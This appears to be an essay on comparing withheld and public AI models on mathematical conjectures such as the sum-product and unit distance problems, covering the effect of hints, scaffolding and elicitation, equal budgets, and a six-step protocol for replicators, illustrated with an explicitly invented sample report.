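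Huang's experiment makes Ma's success look less like luck. Number fields of growing degree disprove both conjectures, and in seven of eight runs GPT-5.5 Pro found a way to use them without a person selecting the idea. The version he used was released before the human proof and could not search the web, so it cannot have copied that proof. The runs also produced different arguments, and two of the seven proofs avoid a tool that all the published proofs use, which is further evidence against copying. But the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, and the sum-product theorem may be the easier result to prove.

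Huang concludes that an autonomous disproof was well within the reach of a public model before people found one. His runs support this only for a model that was told which statement to prove. He suggests that a user who didn't know which to choose could ask the model once for a proof and once for a disproof. The user would still need a reason to choose this conjecture, which is also the limit of Hoel's suggestion for automating Ma's hints.

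Nobody can give a model Huang's hint for the whole-number version of the sum-product conjecture, because nobody knows whether that version is true or false. It is one of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and all five models in the benchmark failed on it. The missing hint may not be the only reason. The benchmark required a Lean proof and used GPT-5.5 instead of the stronger Pro version, and the conjecture may be true but very hard to prove.

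Hints help people too. Mathematicians had worked on the sum-product conjecture for decades, but the disproof for real numbers came soon after the unit distance proof showed what large number fields could do. The disproof had been hard to find partly because hardly anyone had looked in that direction.

### The comparison that would decide

To find out how much better a withheld model is than a public one, someone would have to run both on the same problem, with and without the hint, at equal budgets. The table shows what is known for each combination.

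| Case | Withheld model, no hint | Withheld model, hint | Public model, no hint | Public model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | About half of attempts at the largest budget | Empty | Empty | One success, attempts unknown |
| Olympiad gold | 5 of 6 problems for OpenAI's model | Empty | 5 of 6 problems in a scaffold, failed runs unknown | The same score, failed runs unknown |
| OpenBSD flaw | Found in a search of about 1,000 runs | Empty | Empty | 3 of 6 of Vidoc's runs on the right file |
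| October manuscripts | 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems | Empty | Some successes, unverified | Empty |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 conjectures | Empty | 0 of 68 for each of four models | Empty |

The sum-product experiment fills only the last column, with 7 successes in 8 runs. Google's run on the unit distance problem also used a public model, but it is unclear which column it belongs in. The benchmark scores of Reflection 70B, o3 and GPT-6 Astra do not fit this scheme because the main differences were in the model version and the harness.

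Only FrontierMath Erdős compared the models at roughly equal budgets, and it had no hints available. Nobody has published a result for a withheld model given a hint in any of these cases. Laboratories have little reason to run that test after their model has succeeded without help, but it would show what the withheld model is better at. Suppose the withheld model succeeds in 50% of runs without the hint and the public model in 5%, and that the hint raises the public model to 50%. If the hint raises the withheld model only to 55%, the two are almost equal with the hint, and the withheld model's advantage lies in choosing a direction. If the hint raises it to 95%, the withheld model is also much better at carrying out the proof.

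The comparison need not take much compute. Ten runs per combination would be enough to detect a large gap. If one model succeeded in five of ten runs and the other in none, the probability that all five successes would fall to the first model by chance is less than 2%. At the average length of Huang's runs, 40 runs would use about 5.3 million reasoning tokens, roughly half of what ten long runs of the olympiad procedure could use on a single problem, though a harder problem would need longer runs.

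"Equal budgets" can mean equal tokens or equal money, and a careful report would give both. Equal tokens favour a larger model, because each of its tokens takes more computing. Equal money is fairer to a customer, but a withheld model may not have a price yet, which is how Astra overspent in FrontierMath Erdős.

Outsiders can fill in only the two columns for the public model. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI may already have the missing figure, because it wrote that it had measured the success rate of "our models", in the plural, with different amounts of computing. If it tested GPT-5.5 Pro with the original prompt, it could say how much better its new model was.

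### Whether older models get a fair test

One objection to the controls proposed in The Intrinsic Perspective is that a laboratory has little incentive to try hard with the old model. A single simple attempt with last year's model would count as a control, but one failure is compatible with almost any success rate.

Recent work on elicitation gives this objection some support. Lin and colleagues tested their scaffold on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from leading conferences in theoretical computer science. According to an automatic grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of them alone and 54.0% in the scaffold. The scaffold put it about level with Google's Deep Think version, which scored 52.0% without it. GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68.0% without the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore trails GPT-5.6 Pro by about 38 points when neither has the scaffold, and by 14 points when only Gemini has it.

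Neither figure measures the true gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Pro might also improve in the scaffold, but nobody has reported testing this. The scaffold also uses far more computation than one direct answer, since it starts by generating 32 candidate strategies. Some of the theorems date from 2020, so the models may have seen the published proofs in training, though that would help them with or without the scaffold.

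Combining models raised the score again. Lin and colleagues ran the scaffold separately with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 55.0%. They then had Flash write eight critiques of Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof. If Flash judged the proof correct in at least five of them, they submitted it, and otherwise they submitted Flash's own. This method scored 71.0%, 3 points above GPT-5.6 Pro, but on 300 problems that difference could be due to chance.

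Huang and Yang's olympiad procedure and the two settings that OpenAI switched on for ARC-AGI-3 point the same way.

Adding features to a scaffold does not always improve results, however. The scaffold in FrontierMath Erdős let a model delegate work to copies of itself, keep a permanent memory and consult a library of papers. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test of these features on OEIS Open, a set of conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, in which neither the more elaborate agent nor the library improved on a basic agent with minimal tools.

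Instructions can also distract a model. In the first attempts, Jenne and colleagues asked for citations and allowed web searches, and the median attempt made 18 searches. Some answers seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem, so the researchers removed web search from later attempts. Those attempts produced 43 more proposed answers, but they also used stronger models and included the earlier failed attempts in the prompt, so nobody can say how much the change in instructions contributed.

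The objection is therefore strongest when a laboratory's evidence is a moderate gap in scores and the older model had only a plain prompt. It is weaker when the older model had the same scaffold and budget and failed on problems that the new model solved repeatedly, as with Astra and the public models on two of the Erdős conjectures. Even then, a different scaffold might have helped the older models more.

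Poor elicitation can also hide the strengths of a new model. Users have had months to learn how to get good work from a public model, while a laboratory's staff may have had only days with the new one. A laboratory could reduce both problems by publishing the scaffold, the budget and the failed runs for the older model, and by inviting outsiders to improve on that model's result before the announcement.

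### What a replicator can report within a day

Someone with access to a public model can fill both of its columns quickly, because the runs can go on at the same time. A useful first report needs six steps:

1. Before starting, write down the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs, the budget for each and what will count as success.
2. Switch off web search and other tools that could find the published answer. Check that the model's training ended before the announcement.
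3. Run the laboratory's own prompt ten times without changes. If the prompt is not public, use a plain statement of the problem that doesn't say which answer is right.
4. Add the hint, preferably as a single sentence, and run it ten more times.
5. Report every run, including crashes and refusals, together with the cost and the number of tokens.
6. State which part of the result each run reached, how many outputs someone has checked, and who checked them. Count the wrong proofs that the model presented as complete.

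Huang's paper comes close to this standard. He gives the model version, settings and full prompts, and he published the outputs of all eight runs, including the failure. But he did not run the model without the hint, and he checked the proofs himself.

Checking is the slowest step, since a number theorist may need days to read several long proofs. A replicator can still publish on the first day by labeling the remaining outputs as unchecked. For software flaws, the equivalent check is to also run the model on repaired code and count the false alarms.

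The following invented report on the unit distance conjecture shows how little space this takes. GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026 version), without search or tools, received OpenAI's prompt ten times and never produced a valid disproof. It then received the same prompt ten more times with an added sentence saying that the conjecture is false. Four of these runs produced what looked like a complete disproof, and a number theorist has read two of them and found both correct. Five produced arguments with obvious errors, and in one the model gave up.

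Given these figures, the success rate without the hint is probably below 26%. If the two unread disproofs are also correct, the hint probably helped, because if it had no effect, all four successes would fall in the hinted group only about 4% of the time. A reader would still need the withheld model's success rate with the same prompts and budget to learn how far ahead it is.
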